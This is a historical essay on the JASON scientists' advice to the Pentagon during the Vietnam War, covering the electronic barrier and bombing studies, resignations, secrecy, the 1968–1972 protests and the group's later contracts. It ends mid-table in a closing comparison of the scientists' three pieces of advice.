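John Baldeschwieler, a Stanford chemist who advised the Army and helped with the barrier's sensors, left a fuller account of what a visiting scientist saw. He spent a month in Vietnam, where he worked on a device to detect people in the jungle by their smell, with disappointing results. At one briefing, an officer showed him a graph of an index that measured the government's control of the villages. The index had risen in a straight line since the mid-1960s. Baldeschwieler asked when large numbers of American troops had arrived, then pointed out that their arrival had made no difference to the line, and the room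 went silent. He also remembered wondering why anyone would shoot at him when he was "just trying to get the technology straight." He told these stories in 2001, and he may have embellished them over the years.

Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, worked for both JASON and the President's Science Advisory Committee. On December 30, 1967, he wrote to Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, urging a halt to the bombing in the far north of North Vietnam, mainly because it might win back young Americans who no longer believed their leaders wanted peace. In the same letter, he suggested that the committee study how technology could help missions into Cambodia and Laos. Hornig forwarded the letter to Walt Rostow and praised Drell for not letting his worries interfere with his technical work.

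The science advisory committee delivered its own report on the bombing in the spring of 1968, which Goldberger and MacDonald helped write. The committee found that the bombing had neither weakened Hanoi's resolve nor stopped its supplies, and saw no convincing case for expanding it in the far north. But it also recommended laser-guided bombs, better night-vision equipment and a crash program to improve an air-dropped mine, and saw room for more attacks in Laos.

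General Wheeler accepted the technical recommendations and rejected the report's reasoning and conclusions. Rostow told Johnson that he had concentrated on the technical points because they were not controversial. Johnson had already told Rostow that he did not regard bombing as a matter of science. Clark Clifford, the new defense secretary, thought the conclusions were probably valid, but the technical proposals impressed him most. The Pentagon was already working on many of them, so the scientists may not have added much. Even so, officials were most willing to accept advice on how to bomb more effectively.

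### Leaving JASON

JASON's steering committee noted the resignations of Caldwell, Robert Gomer and Bernd Matthias in January 1968, according to minutes that Bridger examined. Freeman Dyson had tentatively offered to resign, and Luis Alvarez and Donald Glaser had become inactive. The minutes do not mention Vietnam. Kenneth Watson, one of JASON's founders, later conceded that opposition to the war may have contributed to some departures but denied there had been a "great exodus." Three resignations and two inactive members were a noticeable loss for a group of about 40, but some of the five may have had reasons other than the war. Caldwell apparently left JASON but stayed on the barrier committee.

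Dyson had already refused to work on the barrier. In his 1979 memoir, he wrote that defending a fixed line was morally better than battering a whole country, but that a defensive strategy could not make a wrong war right. He thought the barrier's goals were illusory, but he did not condemn the friends who worked on it in the hope of saving lives.

Kendall made the clearest break with advising from the inside, although it took him several years. He remembered resigning from the barrier committee not long after Kistiakowsky did, then drifting out of JASON by about 1973, when the group was reorganizing and quietly dropped a lot of people. His dates are not always reliable. He placed the barrier study in the summer after a 1963 counterinsurgency study, about two years too early.

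In March 1969, Kendall helped start the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of mostly MIT staff and faculty who wanted to influence policy through public argument. Because he still had security clearances, he stayed away from questions of military strategy and organized the group's environmental work. The weapons side collapsed within about 18 months, but the environmental side survived, and by 1973 Kendall was well known as a critic of nuclear reactor safety. He told Aaserud that he had given up inside advice to be more effective, not out of moral principle. Officials could ignore advisers they disagreed with, he said, and outsiders had somewhat more room to act.

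### Secrecy and loyalty

Security law barred advisers from revealing the contents of their reports, but not from saying they opposed the war. Custom did much to discourage that. Kistiakowsky told Langer that in the late 1950s and early 1960s hardly any scientist with access to secrets spoke publicly about military matters. He had qualms about testifying for the nuclear test ban treaty in 1963, even though he was supporting the administration. Jerome Wiesner, interviewed with him, said that people still considered it bad taste for even a part-time adviser to enter a public debate. Some had criticized Garwin for testifying against the government's plans for a supersonic airliner.

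In his early work on the war, Kistiakowsky saw himself as part of a "Loyal Opposition" that worked through official channels. In November 1967 he declined to join a colleague's antiwar campaign because he did not want to endanger the barrier project. He had therefore given up speaking out publicly in return for a promise that McNamara had not kept and might never have been able to keep. After he resigned, he could say he opposed the war, but secrecy still kept him from revealing that scientists had twice advised the Pentagon that the bombing was failing.

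Secrecy also made it hard for the scientists to answer their critics. When protesters in Paris asked Gell-Mann about his Pentagon work in 1972, he replied, "I am not free to answer," according to Brown and colleagues.

The advisers disagreed about whether the secrecy was justified. Kendall thought the matters JASON dealt with were properly secret. By 1971 Wiesner had concluded that secrecy had harmed the country much more than complete openness would have. Even so, he regarded breaking the security laws as civil disobedience, which needed a good reason, and he did not think answering Langer's questions was one.

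The custom of silence was weakening by then. Wiesner had publicly opposed the government's missile defense plans since the fall of 1967, when he stopped working on the inside. Keith Brueckner, who had left JASON in 1963 after disputes at IDA, kept consulting for the defense establishment during the war. But Bialek recounts that in May 1970 he called for an immediate American withdrawal, and that the next year he and his wife hosted an antiwar fundraiser with Jane Fonda.

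### How they judged their own part

Kistiakowsky called his work through official channels "a bitter experience." He told Langer that in August 1966 the scientists had argued heatedly about whether to show McNamara the barrier plan, because they were unsure it was feasible. Wiesner did not think they had ever argued about the politics. If he was right, they examined the mines and sensors much more closely than what would make Johnson stop the bombing.

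MacDonald drew almost the opposite lesson at JASON's 25th anniversary in 1984. He thought the project had worked well as advice because the scientists had a client with the power to act, kept mostly to technical questions and left the design flexible. Those conditions helped get the system built, but Bridger points out that they had also disillusioned Kistiakowsky. The client decided what the system was for, and the flexible design made it easy to use in the ground war.

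In 1986, Kendall thought that JASON's impact on Vietnam had been "nil or close to nil" and that expecting anything else had been unrealistic. He had no qualms about his part and said he would do it again in similar circumstances. If he had known the government would ignore the advice, he would have quit earlier, "but probably not much earlier."

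## Why did campuses turn against the scientists, and what did the protests change?

The first campus protests were against IDA, the research center that administered JASON. Few students had heard of JASON at the time. Twelve universities sponsored IDA and had seats on its board, and students who opposed the war saw this as a partnership in military research. By September 1967 the public knew that the Pentagon was building a barrier in Vietnam, but the scientists' part in it was still secret.

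### Princeton and Columbia, 1967–68

IDA leased a building from Princeton University for one of its branches, and the university's president, Robert Goheen, sat on IDA's board. The Daily Princetonian's *Peace in Palmer Square* (2019) recounts that in October 1967 the local chapter of Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a radical student organization, wrote to Goheen objecting to Princeton's membership in IDA. On October 23 SDS blocked the entrance to the branch, and police arrested 31 demonstrators. Antiwar protest at the university had been peaceful until that month, according to Princeton University Archives' *Even Princeton* (2016).

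The students had targeted a branch of IDA that had little to do with the barrier. It worked mainly on cryptography, as Glassman reported in *Vote of Princeton Faculty Could Lead To End of University Ties*. Several JASON members, including Goldberger and Dyson, worked nearby, but the list of members that later protesters relied on did not appear until 1970. In March 1968 the faculty approved a report that could end the university's ties with IDA. On May 2 more than 1,100 people marched on the administration building, the largest demonstration in Princeton's history, according to SNAC's *Princeton University. Special Committee on the Structure of the University*. Their grievances included IDA, military recruiting, and the rules on women visitors in dormitories.

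Columbia University had joined IDA in 1959, and its president, Grayson Kirk, served on IDA's executive committee. When people asked about the connection, Ralph Halford, a dean, denied it. The Sticking Place's *Chronology of Events* (2018) quotes him as saying that such things "are not in the purview of faculty or students" and are for the trustees to decide. The connection became public in 1967, and because of the denial, students also complained that the university had hidden it from them.

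In March 1968, students demonstrated against IDA inside Columbia's main administration building, defying Kirk's ban on indoor protests, and Kirk disciplined six SDS leaders. On April 23, students occupied Hamilton Hall, the first of several buildings they seized. They demanded that Columbia cut all ties with IDA and that Kirk and a trustee named Burden resign from IDA's executive committee, according to ZNetwork's *NYU and Columbia University’s IDA Pentagon Connection*, an account sympathetic to the students. They also wanted Columbia to stop building a gymnasium in a Harlem park, an issue that had united several campus groups after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., according to CNN (2024).

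The sponsoring universities quickly gave in to the protests. The University of Chicago and Tulane had already announced that they were leaving when IDA's trustees voted in late June to end university sponsorship. At least a third of the trustees would come from universities, but they would serve as individuals. Physics Today reported the change in August 1968. IDA's general manager, Norman Christeller, told the magazine that the universities' role had been to ensure that IDA did not become "a handmaiden of the government." The protesters thought that university sponsorship made secret war research look respectable.

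The vote had little effect on the research. The Defense Department paid for about 95 percent of IDA's contract work, and the magazine predicted that the institute would continue much as before. JASON depended even less on the sponsors, because ARPA funded it and its members joined as individuals. The Princeton branch also stayed open, and protesters besieged it in May 1970.

### What the Pentagon Papers revealed

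JASON's existence was no longer a secret by then. The same article in *Physics Today* named several of its leaders and mentioned that the group studied missile defense and the Vietnam War. In April 1970 an antiwar newspaper, *The Student Mobilizer*, published leaked minutes of a 1967 JASON meeting on how to suppress insurgents in Thailand. According to the minutes, Gell-Mann asked whether researchers could find out how "increasing police density or ear cutting" affected villagers' attitudes. He was asking about the effects of these measures, not recommending them, but he treated mutilation as something to study alongside police numbers. Protesters quoted the remark for years.

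The Pentagon Papers, which newspapers began publishing in June 1971, revealed what JASON had proposed. *JASON in Europe* (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023) overstates the group's earlier secrecy when it says that scientists who opposed the war knew nothing about JASON until that year. The longer edition of the Papers that followed printed the core of the barrier plan, including the quantities of mines and cluster bombs, along with the scientists' verdict on the bombing of the North. In the later dispute, critics quoted the list of weapons and JASON's defenders quoted the verdict from the same pages.

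Protests against individual JASON members began in the spring of 1972. The Pentagon Papers had already provided evidence of JASON's work on the war, and the issue became urgent when the United States resumed heavy bombing of North Vietnam.

### The occupation at Columbia

Five Columbia physicists belonged to JASON: Norman Christ, Henry Foley, Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Malvin Ruderman. From March 1972, a group called Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action (SESPA) picketed Pupin Hall, the physics building, every Wednesday. On April 24, SESPA members, Columbia students and professors from twenty colleges in the New York area occupied the building and stayed for four days.

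In Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation* (1972), the occupiers described their occupation as nonviolent civil disobedience against the air war and JASON's work. They wrote that they had made "no demand that anyone be fired" and wanted to appeal to the members' consciences. Foley thought the purpose was to force him and his colleagues out of JASON. Both descriptions can be true, since the occupiers wanted the five members to renounce JASON but did not ask Columbia to dismiss them.

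On April 28 Foley and Ruderman answered with a full-page advertisement in the student newspaper. They argued that members chose their own problems and worked as individuals, that the group's main work on Vietnam had been to condemn the bombing, and that military research would go on without JASON. The occupiers replied that the barrier study had plainly been a group effort and that IDA's own annual reports described work on Vietnam in 1967 as well. The occupiers had the stronger case on both points. Neither side mentioned that JASON had studied the bombing again in December 1967.

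Foley and Ruderman had cited the Pentagon Papers historians, who wrote that the scientists, having condemned the bombing, were under some obligation to offer an alternative. The occupiers' best reply was that if JASON really was free to choose its problems, nothing had obliged it to design a new weapon system. In fact, McNamara had put a barrier at the top of his list before the study began. The scientists could have refused, but they probably would have lost much of his attention.

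After the occupation, the protesters went to the physicists' homes. In June they picketed Ruderman's apartment building in Greenwich Village, and in August they held a 24-hour vigil outside Foley's. Physics Today reported that Foley received a couple of poison-pen letters afterward. Harold Lewis, JASON's chairman, wrote to SESPA's Charles Schwartz in October that one family had received anonymous calls threatening the lives of its children. Schwartz and another activist, Martin Brown, replied that SESPA did not advocate threats. But they called the comparison with the war absurd and said the secrecy of people like Lewis had driven some opponents to desperate acts.

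### Paris, Rome and Corsica

Some of the European protesters had been studying American weapons for years. In 1967 the Italian physicist Marcello Cini and the French physicist Jean-Pierre Vigier investigated bombs and their effects in Vietnam for the International War Crimes Tribunal, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell had set up. Vigier reported that fragmentation bombs could not destroy concrete or steel and were mainly designed to kill people. The tribunal, which had no legal authority, found the United States guilty of genocide. Some scholars have called its verdicts biased. Cini and his colleagues already knew what cluster bombs did when they read that JASON had recommended them.

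Gell-Mann went to Paris in June 1972 to lecture at the Collège de France on quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. On June 13, members of an antiwar group from the university at Orsay read out a leaflet about his work for JASON. They asked how he could worry about highways spoiling the American countryside and ignore some 20 million bomb craters in Vietnam. He said he had come to talk about physics.

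The accounts disagree about what happened next. Weinrub (1972), in *European Confrontation Spoils Jason's Summer Vacation*, reprints a *Le Monde* report that Gell-Mann left the hall after 19 minutes and spoke to a much smaller audience in another room. *Physics Today* reported that he gave his planned lecture that day, and that college administrators escorted him to the street when the protesters returned the next day. The Orsay group boasted on a poster that "scientific workers threw him out." The first two accounts are consistent if he lectured in the second room on June 13 and had to leave the building on June 14, though it is less clear who removed him.

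Sidney Drell faced similar protests in Rome in early July. Demonstrators demanded that he denounce American policy and renounce his role in JASON. He refused but talked for ten minutes about JASON and advising the government. The demonstrators then left. About fifteen minutes into his physics lecture, a larger group came in with a bullhorn, and Drell gathered his papers and walked out.

Three weeks later Drell was due to teach at a summer school in Cargèse, Corsica. Twenty of the thirty students signed a declaration protesting American scientists' membership in JASON. The declaration contained no demands of Drell, but a few students wrote on the blackboards that they would not let "the war professor" speak until he had denounced his part in the group and condemned American war crimes. Drell offered to discuss JASON after his first lecture, but the students wanted the discussion first. He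 asked those who wanted the lecture to stand, and about five did. The director, Maurice Lévy, gave the students until noon the next day to find a solution, then closed the school a week early.

Both sides at Cargèse said they were willing to talk about JASON, but the school closed because they could not agree on whether that discussion or Drell's physics lecture should come first. Drell wanted to lecture first because he thought his politics had no bearing on his right to teach physics. The students believed that scientists could not separate pure research from military advice, and that letting him lecture first would mean accepting the separation.

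### Varenna and Trieste

In August about 60 participants in a summer school on the history of physics at Varenna, in northern Italy, signed a statement condemning scientists who had "willingly involved themselves in the waging of this war." The signers included Hendrik Casimir, the president of the European Physical Society, so the criticism no longer came only from students and radicals. The school's organizers also agreed to give up a NATO grant.

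When activists circulated the same statement at a physics conference in Batavia, Illinois, only 21 of more than 700 participants signed it, and most of those were Europeans. Weinrub suggested that Americans might fear JASON's influence or hold government advisory posts themselves. That October, Physics Today reported a survey of American faculty in which 67 percent of physicists wanted an immediate withdrawal or a smaller American role in Vietnam, so support for the war does not explain why so few Americans signed. Many physicists evidently opposed the war but were unwilling to condemn colleagues by name.

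The largest confrontation took place in Trieste, where a conference on the history of modern physics opened on September 18. The five JASON physicists there included John Wheeler, Eugene Wigner, Townes and Weinberg. About 300 people denounced them as war criminals. Wigner, who supported the war, answered that he was "flattered" by the accusations. The organizers moved the meeting to another building, and police fought with protesters outside. In a letter about the conference, the protesters claimed, without giving evidence, that JASON had advised on plastic fragmentation bombs and on laser-guided bombs used against dikes.

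Weinberg had wanted nothing to do with the war, and his known contribution was the report arguing against nuclear weapons. The protesters still accused him because they treated membership in JASON as an offense in itself.

### The critics' case

In December 1972 the Berkeley chapter of SESPA published *Science Against the People*, the most thorough attack on JASON. Brown and colleagues, who wrote it, had interviewed several JASON members that summer. They called on JASON scientists to stop all work for the Pentagon, repudiate American military policy and reveal what they knew, as Daniel Ellsberg had done by leaking the Pentagon Papers.

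Much of the critics' case was that the scientists were responsible for the foreseeable uses of their work. Advisers cannot know everything a client will do with an invention, but the barrier would cause harm even if used as planned. The plan called for mines and cluster bombs in quantities that made sense only for mass killing, and the government was already fighting a war that several of the scientists thought wrong. They privately hoped the barrier would replace the bombing, but they had no power to ensure that it did.

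Brown and colleagues had evidence that some advisers had gone further. In 1971 General John Deane, who then ran Starbird's old organization, told a congressional committee that the Pentagon had planned to close it, but that members of its scientific advisory committee had persuaded John Foster to reconsider. Deane named Garwin, Lewis, Caldwell, Deitchman and two others. The organization then received a new mission to develop sensors for use around the world. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the scientists only gave the Pentagon a plan to end one war, which the military then misused.

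The second charge was that the scientists' prestige helped the war. McNamara had valued these advisers partly because the public did not associate them with his academic critics. The Columbia occupiers argued that famous physicists gave JASON legitimacy and that their refusal to cooperate would have put real pressure on the government. They cited officials who had called academic scientists vital to defense, including Foster, who told senators in 1969 that cooperation with independent experts was "the core of our capacity for technical superiority." Foster was defending a research budget at the time, so he had reason to flatter the universities. A boycott might have deprived McNamara of a respectable argument for the barrier, but Starbird's engineers could probably have built the equipment anyway.

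The critics' third argument concerned universities, where a professor's colleagues can normally read, check and object to the work. Nobody at Columbia or Berkeley could do this with a JASON report. When outsiders criticized the war, insiders could reply that only people with clearances knew the facts. Several members told Brown and colleagues that they relied on their own consciences to decide whether to keep advising. The pamphlet called this "enormously arrogant" because the decisions affected people who could not question them.

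The two jobs were also hard to separate. Watson reportedly told his interviewers that his JASON problems and his university research often overlapped, and Townes kept a safe for classified papers in his campus office. Both men rejected the pamphlet's summaries of their interviews, but its description of the safe also drew on the safe's labels. The pamphlet asked why a university that banned secret research projects should let its professors do secret consulting.

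### The scientists' replies

Goldberger told Brown and colleagues that the country needed a defense establishment and that someone competent had to challenge its worst technical ideas. He said JASON members had been among the most effective opponents of a national missile defense system because their inside experience made them credible. Drell told protesters at Berkeley that the government needed critics "not just on the outside, but on the inside too."

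The pamphlet answered that insiders criticized only the means. It said JASON had opposed the bombing because it was failing and had not argued that it was wrong. This was true of the reports, but critics could not tell from them what the scientists believed. Weinberg and Gomer, for example, had deliberately kept their moral objections out of the nuclear study. Lewis recalled in 1986 that JASON had once sent him to tell the Pentagon that the group wanted the war stopped, and that he told an official one level below the secretary. If his memory was right, some members did what the critics accused them of failing to do. The critics had no way to learn of it, which supports their complaint about secrecy.

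In other replies, the scientists cited harm they had prevented. Goldberger wrote to a critic that the military was to blame because the Pentagon had used the barrier in addition to the bombing instead of in place of it. The astronomer Edwin Salpeter, who had recently left JASON, defended its work as an effort to avoid nuclear war.

The two sides argued most directly in Physics Today's *Protestors vs Jason*, an exchange of letters in April 1973. Cini and five other European physicists answered three defenses of JASON: that it also worked on arms control, that its members opposed the war as citizens, and that they hoped to change policy from inside. The physicists wrote that an arms treaty did not help the Vietnamese, on whom the United States was using almost everything except nuclear weapons. They considered the members' private opinions irrelevant because JASON had responded to the Pentagon's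 request for technical help by proposing a barrier instead of calling for an end to the war. On the claim of influence, they cited the more than 7.5 million tons of bombs and other munitions dropped on Indochina and asked whether its people should be grateful that the total was not higher.

The bomb tonnage shows that the advisers did not stop the war, but it cannot test the scientists' claim that the war would have been worse without them. The letter also compared this defense to the excuses of French collaborators who said they had saved some Jews from the Nazis. Hans Bethe had already objected to that analogy in private and asked for a factual discussion.

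Dyson called the letter more reasoned than earlier criticism and answered only for himself. He wrote that if his nuclear study had no effect, it could have done no great harm, and if it had some effect, he was proud to have helped avert a far greater tragedy. This works as a defense of the nuclear study, but it does not answer the charge about prestige, since advice that changes nothing can still make a government look well advised. It also does not cover the barrier, which Dyson had refused to work on.

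Drell wrote that the Europeans could not know his views, because their colleagues had turned down his offers to discuss them. He thought that demanding "political and moral purification" before a scientist could speak set a dangerous precedent. The critics explained in their letter why they were angry, but not why a lecturer should have to give an approved political answer before teaching physics. The French physicist Alfred Kastler had raised a similar problem in July, when he asked the Orsay group whether they would also boycott a meeting with Andrei Sakharov, who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and then campaigned for arms control.

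Townes also appealed to academic freedom in objecting to the pamphlet. Brown and colleagues replied that the principle existed to protect unpopular scholars from powerful people, and that he was using it to hide work done for such people. This was a strong answer about secret consulting, but it did not justify breaking up lectures.

The editors had also invited Gell-Mann to reply, but the magazine printed no reply from him with the others. He was the only one of the three named on the title page of the barrier report. Readers therefore saw a defense of the nuclear study and a defense of the right to lecture, but none of the barrier's designers explained why they had recommended the cluster bombs.

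### *Science* takes up the dispute

*Science* had already published a long article on the controversy by Deborah Shapley on February 2, 1973. According to Ienna and Turchetti, Shapley heard both sides but presented the JASON members largely as victims of an attack. She traced the barrier to a Harvard law professor and defense strategists, and suggested that the JASON scientists had endorsed it only to weaken the military's case for more bombing.

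The article was right that the idea of a barrier came from Roger Fisher, but JASON members had designed the system of sensors and air strikes and chosen its weapons. Schwartz and Brown replied in *Science* that the article excused the scientists. They argued that the scientists had accepted a secret and subordinate role and so cut themselves off from any other way of opposing the war.

The protesters' use of names also did harm. The pamphlet's list of JASON members, updated from the 1970 list, still included Gomer and Caldwell, who had resigned more than four years earlier, and Kistiakowsky, who had quit the barrier committee over the war. Lewis had refused to correct the list for fear of more harassment, which protected current members but left former ones exposed.

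### What changed, and what did not

The protests of 1968 ended the universities' formal sponsorship of IDA. The protests of 1972 tried to persuade individuals, and their effects are harder to find. Most of the known departures came before the 1972 campaign. Physics Today put JASON's membership at about 40 in 1968, 35 in 1972 and 50 in 2002. These figures do not show how many younger scientists turned down an invitation because of Vietnam, but the group evidently found enough who accepted.

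JASON moved from IDA to SRI, a research institute in California, in the early 1970s, about when Kendall remembered the group reorganizing. The protests may have made a fresh start attractive, but the move changed only who managed the contract. JASON kept its clearances and its military sponsor. It later moved to the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government.

JASON did broaden its subjects. In 1979 its scientists produced an early report on how carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would warm the climate, and later studies covered acid rain, health records and the monitoring of greenhouse gases. The protests do not fully explain this change, because IDA had opened an office for civilian work in 1969, and by 1972 JASON was already working on problems for the Department of Transportation. About half of JASON's work was still classified decades later.

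Activists claimed a larger success in Congress. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* links the campus campaigns to the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the research the Defense Department could fund. The wider movement against military research may have helped pass the amendment, but the 1972 campaign against JASON came too late to contribute, since Congress first passed it in 1969.

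The protests also affected how physicists discussed politics. In 1967 Physics Today had rejected a letter from Schwartz opposing scientists' work on weapons, and the American Physical Society then rejected his proposal to let members debate such issues. After more pressure, the society created a Forum on Physics and Society, and the magazine began to print disputes like the one over JASON. Ienna and Turchetti note that SESPA and other radical groups soon had less room in the forum.

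### Trouble with the sponsors

The later threats to JASON came from the Pentagon. In the winter of 2001–02, DARPA, the successor to ARPA, ended its relationship of some 40 years with JASON after the group refused to let it choose three new members. JASON's founders had insisted on choosing their own colleagues, and their successors were willing to lose their main sponsor to keep that right. In May 2002 JASON signed a $3.3 million contract with a more senior Pentagon office, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002).

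The Pentagon dropped the group again in 2019. It told MITRE to "close up shop by April 30," according to *Why did Defense end its contract with the legendary Jason group?* (Mecklin, 2019). The decision became public on April 9, when Representative Jim Cooper asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty about it at a hearing on nuclear weapons. Gordon-Hagerty ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile. She replied that she had asked her staff to find out more, according to *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019). On April 25 her agency offered JASON an eight-month contract.

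Congress then helped to restore the Pentagon contract, and JASON survived another competition for it in December 2020. In 2021 the group reported finding no compelling evidence that radio waves or similar weapons had caused "Havana syndrome," a set of unexplained illnesses among American officials. JASON thus lasted at least two years after the cancellation, but it is uncertain whether it was still working in 2025 and 2026.

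## Did the scientists change policy, or lend their names to it?

The scientists influenced the barrier much more than they influenced the bombing. McNamara already wanted a barrier when they began work, but they gave him a design he could order built. Their criticism of the bombing strengthened a case that he and several government agencies were already making. Nothing in the record shows that their nuclear study changed anyone's mind.

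### Competing accounts

The Pentagon historians made the strongest claim for the scientists, writing that their reports had a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on McNamara at the beginning of September 1966. The scientists were eminent, they stated their conclusions bluntly, and they reported just after the petroleum raids had disappointed him. Much of their analysis then reappeared in his October memorandum to Johnson. Bridger quotes a 1972 Senate report that described the bombing study's influence in the same words, but that is probably the historians' judgment repeated rather than a second opinion.

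The historians also wrote that the scientists had endorsed a barrier that McNamara "had asked them to consider." This supports a less flattering account, in which he commissioned a proposal he already favored and got it back with distinguished names attached. Gordon MacDonald, who had worked on the barrier, saw nothing wrong with that. In 1984 he described McNamara as the project's "customer," involved from the very beginning. Brown and colleagues, who were critics of JASON, argued that the ties between elite scientists and officials helped the government carry out decisions with sweeping social consequences "without the knowledge or consent of the people."

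Some of the scientists came to think that the study had drawn them away from opposing the war. One JASON member told *Science* anonymously in 1973 that "obviously we blew it," and that they should have turned McNamara down in 1966 and made a public statement. Donald Glaser blamed the military planners, who he said "used us technically but didn't listen to us." He thought the scientists had given useful advice, which the armed services used without regard for its purpose.

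These accounts conflict less than they seem to. McNamara could have chosen the subject, the scientists could have shaped his decision, and the services could still have determined its outcome.

### How the barrier and the bombing reached the agenda

In January 1966 Kistiakowsky had written to Johnson, urging him to de-escalate the war and hold secure enclaves. McGeorge Bundy, then the national security adviser, curtly rebuffed him. In April, McNamara readily accepted the Cambridge group's offer to study military technology. Bundy and McNamara may simply have had different views, but offering technical help evidently gained the scientists access that criticizing the strategy had not.

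McNamara was not the scientists' only possible source for the idea of a barrier. On April 15, eleven days before McNamara put a fence on his own list, Zacharias sent Gell-Mann a draft plan for the study that included "geographical barriers" as a topic. But Fisher's proposal had reached the Pentagon in January, and Zacharias's group had been meeting officials there. The scientists could have picked up the idea from those officials or from Fisher himself, who taught at Harvard. Either way, a barrier would have been under discussion without them, since Admiral Sharp had sent his objections to an early version a week before Zacharias wrote.

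The draft plan also proposed comparing escalation, the current policy and de-escalation. McNamara's list did not include an assessment of the bombing, so the scientists seem to have broadened the study themselves. But the subject was not new to McNamara. According to Basha i Novosejt, he had by that spring commissioned an independent study of the air war, which found that the bombing had not appreciably affected the North's ability to fight in the South. McNamara was then calling the bombing a "side show of minor military importance."

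### Would McNamara have decided the same way?

McNamara would probably have asked for a ceiling on the bombing without the scientists, because others were giving him similar advice. The CIA had reached its conclusion in March, before the summer study began. In October, Oleg Hoeffding of RAND drafted a report that largely agreed with the scientists. McNamara's analysts argued the same month that more sorties would do little damage to the North, and the Pentagon historians called the resemblance to the scientists' conclusions "striking." Since the analysts worked for McNamara, they might have seen the scientists' reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the CIA's.

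In the passage that McNamara attached to his October memorandum, the scientists called their findings "merely sharpened conclusions of numerous Intelligence summaries." This was too modest in one respect, because they expected even closing the port of Haiphong and continuously cutting the railways to China to make little difference to the war in the South. George Carver of the CIA thought those measures could have a significant impact, though he agreed with McNamara about the results of the existing campaign and supported a ceiling on sorties. The disagreement mattered for any decision to escalate, but McNamara did not have to settle it to recommend a ceiling.

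McNamara also had to worry about money. In the spring he had concluded that he would need $14 billion more than he had budgeted if the buildup continued at the same rate. In a footnote to the October memorandum, he wrote that the danger of inflation would probably limit the number of troops to about 470,000. When he told the chiefs in November that sorties would not increase, the only reason he gave was that he lacked approval for more fighter squadrons.

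The scientists gave McNamara's argument more weight. Their passage in the appendix is more than twice as long as the two intelligence extracts combined, and it includes all five of their main findings. In *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (1974), a chapter of their book on scientists in politics, Primack and von Hippel observe that advisers' main service on major decisions is not providing information, because officials usually get plenty of it from their own staff. This fits McNamara, who already had the facts and could now show Johnson that respected outsiders agreed with him. The scientists' support may have made him bolder, but no document shows that he would have asked for less without it.

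The scientists made more difference to the barrier. They proposed one that aircraft could lay and that might be ready in about a year, instead of the manned wall that Sharp had opposed in April. McNamara drew directly on their report in his orders to General Starbird. He listed problems for Starbird to solve, including getting Gravel mines through foliage, protecting them from moisture and building a better acoustic sensor, almost word for word as the report had listed them.

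McNamara moved faster than his advisers wanted. Kistiakowsky recalled that he had recommended further study but that McNamara preferred to "gamble immediately on putting our rather sketchy proposal into effect." Kistiakowsky wrote this in 1968, after he had resigned, but it is consistent with the scientists' 1966 advice to test the components before deciding whether to deploy the system.

Without the scientists, McNamara might have waited for the Army's trail-blocking devices or pushed for a ground line that needed more troops than he was willing to send. He had talked that spring of spending $2 billion on a barrier, so he would probably have ordered one of some kind. But he would have been much less likely to start a large sensor system in Laos that September.

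### Influence without control

The armed services rejected the scientists' purpose but kept their equipment. In June 1968, General Wheeler told Johnson that the sensors in Laos, originally meant to find trucks for immediate attack, now mainly helped analysts study traffic patterns, choke points and truck parks. The Pentagon was also preparing to test eight combat uses of the barrier's technology for use in ground operations. Paul Dickson, who wrote a history of the electronic battlefield, called the result the "Westmoreland Umbrella."

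Some of these devices would probably have reached Vietnam anyway, since the Army and Navy were already working on sensors and trail-blocking equipment. But McNamara created Starbird's organization, with its large budget and engineers, to carry out the scientists' plan. Their advice therefore had an effect despite military opposition, although much of that effect was unintended.

The bombing continued partly because of military opposition, but the decision was Johnson's, and McNamara was losing influence over him. Basha i Novosejt dates the decline to the failed bombing pause at the beginning of 1966. In June, McNamara gave in on the petroleum raids after trying to delay them, and Johnson later reinstated several targets that McNamara had rejected. By the time the scientists briefed McNamara, he could start a barrier project on his own authority but could not end the bombing.

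The scientists had little effect on the course of the war. Johnson's bombing halt in the North freed so many aircraft that a large campaign over the trail was likely with or without the sensors. The sensors mainly affected where and when some of the bombs fell. Bridger thinks Starbird's organization had its greatest technical influence through advances in sensors, signal processing and computing. These advances outlasted the war, but Zacharias had proposed the study hoping to find a less costly path to a political settlement.

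### Did the study keep critics quiet?

Officials saw a use for scientists who stayed on good terms with the government. In March 1965 Kistiakowsky told Spurgeon Keeny, an arms control specialist in the administration, that some of his colleagues were organizing a letter to Johnson against the war. In a memo, Keeny urged Bundy to meet Kistiakowsky, who he thought could keep some people in Cambridge "from straying too far off the reservation." The memo is good evidence of Keeny's attitude, but not of a plan to distract the scientists with a study. The scientists proposed the study themselves a year later.

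In April 1966 George Rathjens, who headed IDA's weapons evaluation division, wrote to Kistiakowsky that he had become "an instrument for a policy with which I am very much in disagreement." The bombing of the North had brought him close to resigning. He told himself that he might have more influence if he stayed, but he could not tell whether this was true or "just a rationalization for doing the easy thing." Kistiakowsky replied that he felt the same way about Vietnam. He doubted that the summer study would produce anything useful, but he planned to take part because he knew of "no obviously better alternative."

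In *The Advisor's Dilemma* (1974), another chapter of their book, Primack and von Hippel partly blame this kind of silence on a lack of preparation. Scientists seldom discuss such conflicts before they become advisers, so they look to experienced officials for guidance and adopt the officials' confidentiality and team spirit "rather uncritically." Kistiakowsky was not new to advising, but he may have absorbed the officials' code earlier, as Eisenhower's science adviser.

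Open opposition might not have worked any better. Senator J. William Fulbright held televised hearings in February 1966 that condemned the administration's conduct of the war, and Johnson went on escalating. If Kistiakowsky and his colleagues had spoken out that fall, they could not have revealed their findings about the bombing, which were secret. They would have given the antiwar movement some respectable allies and deprived McNamara of their support for the barrier. The study kept some critics quiet, but their silence probably made little difference to the bombing in 1966.

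### Why the barrier went further than the other advice

The scientists gave three pieces of advice in 1966, if the nuclear study counts from the summer when its authors began it:

| Advice | McNamara's earlier view | What the government did | Scientists' likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use nuclear weapons | Firmly against using them | Did not use them | None that the record shows |
| Do not expect heavier bombing to work | Doubted the bombing by spring 1966 | Capped sorties in November 1966, then added targets | Strengthened McNamara's case |
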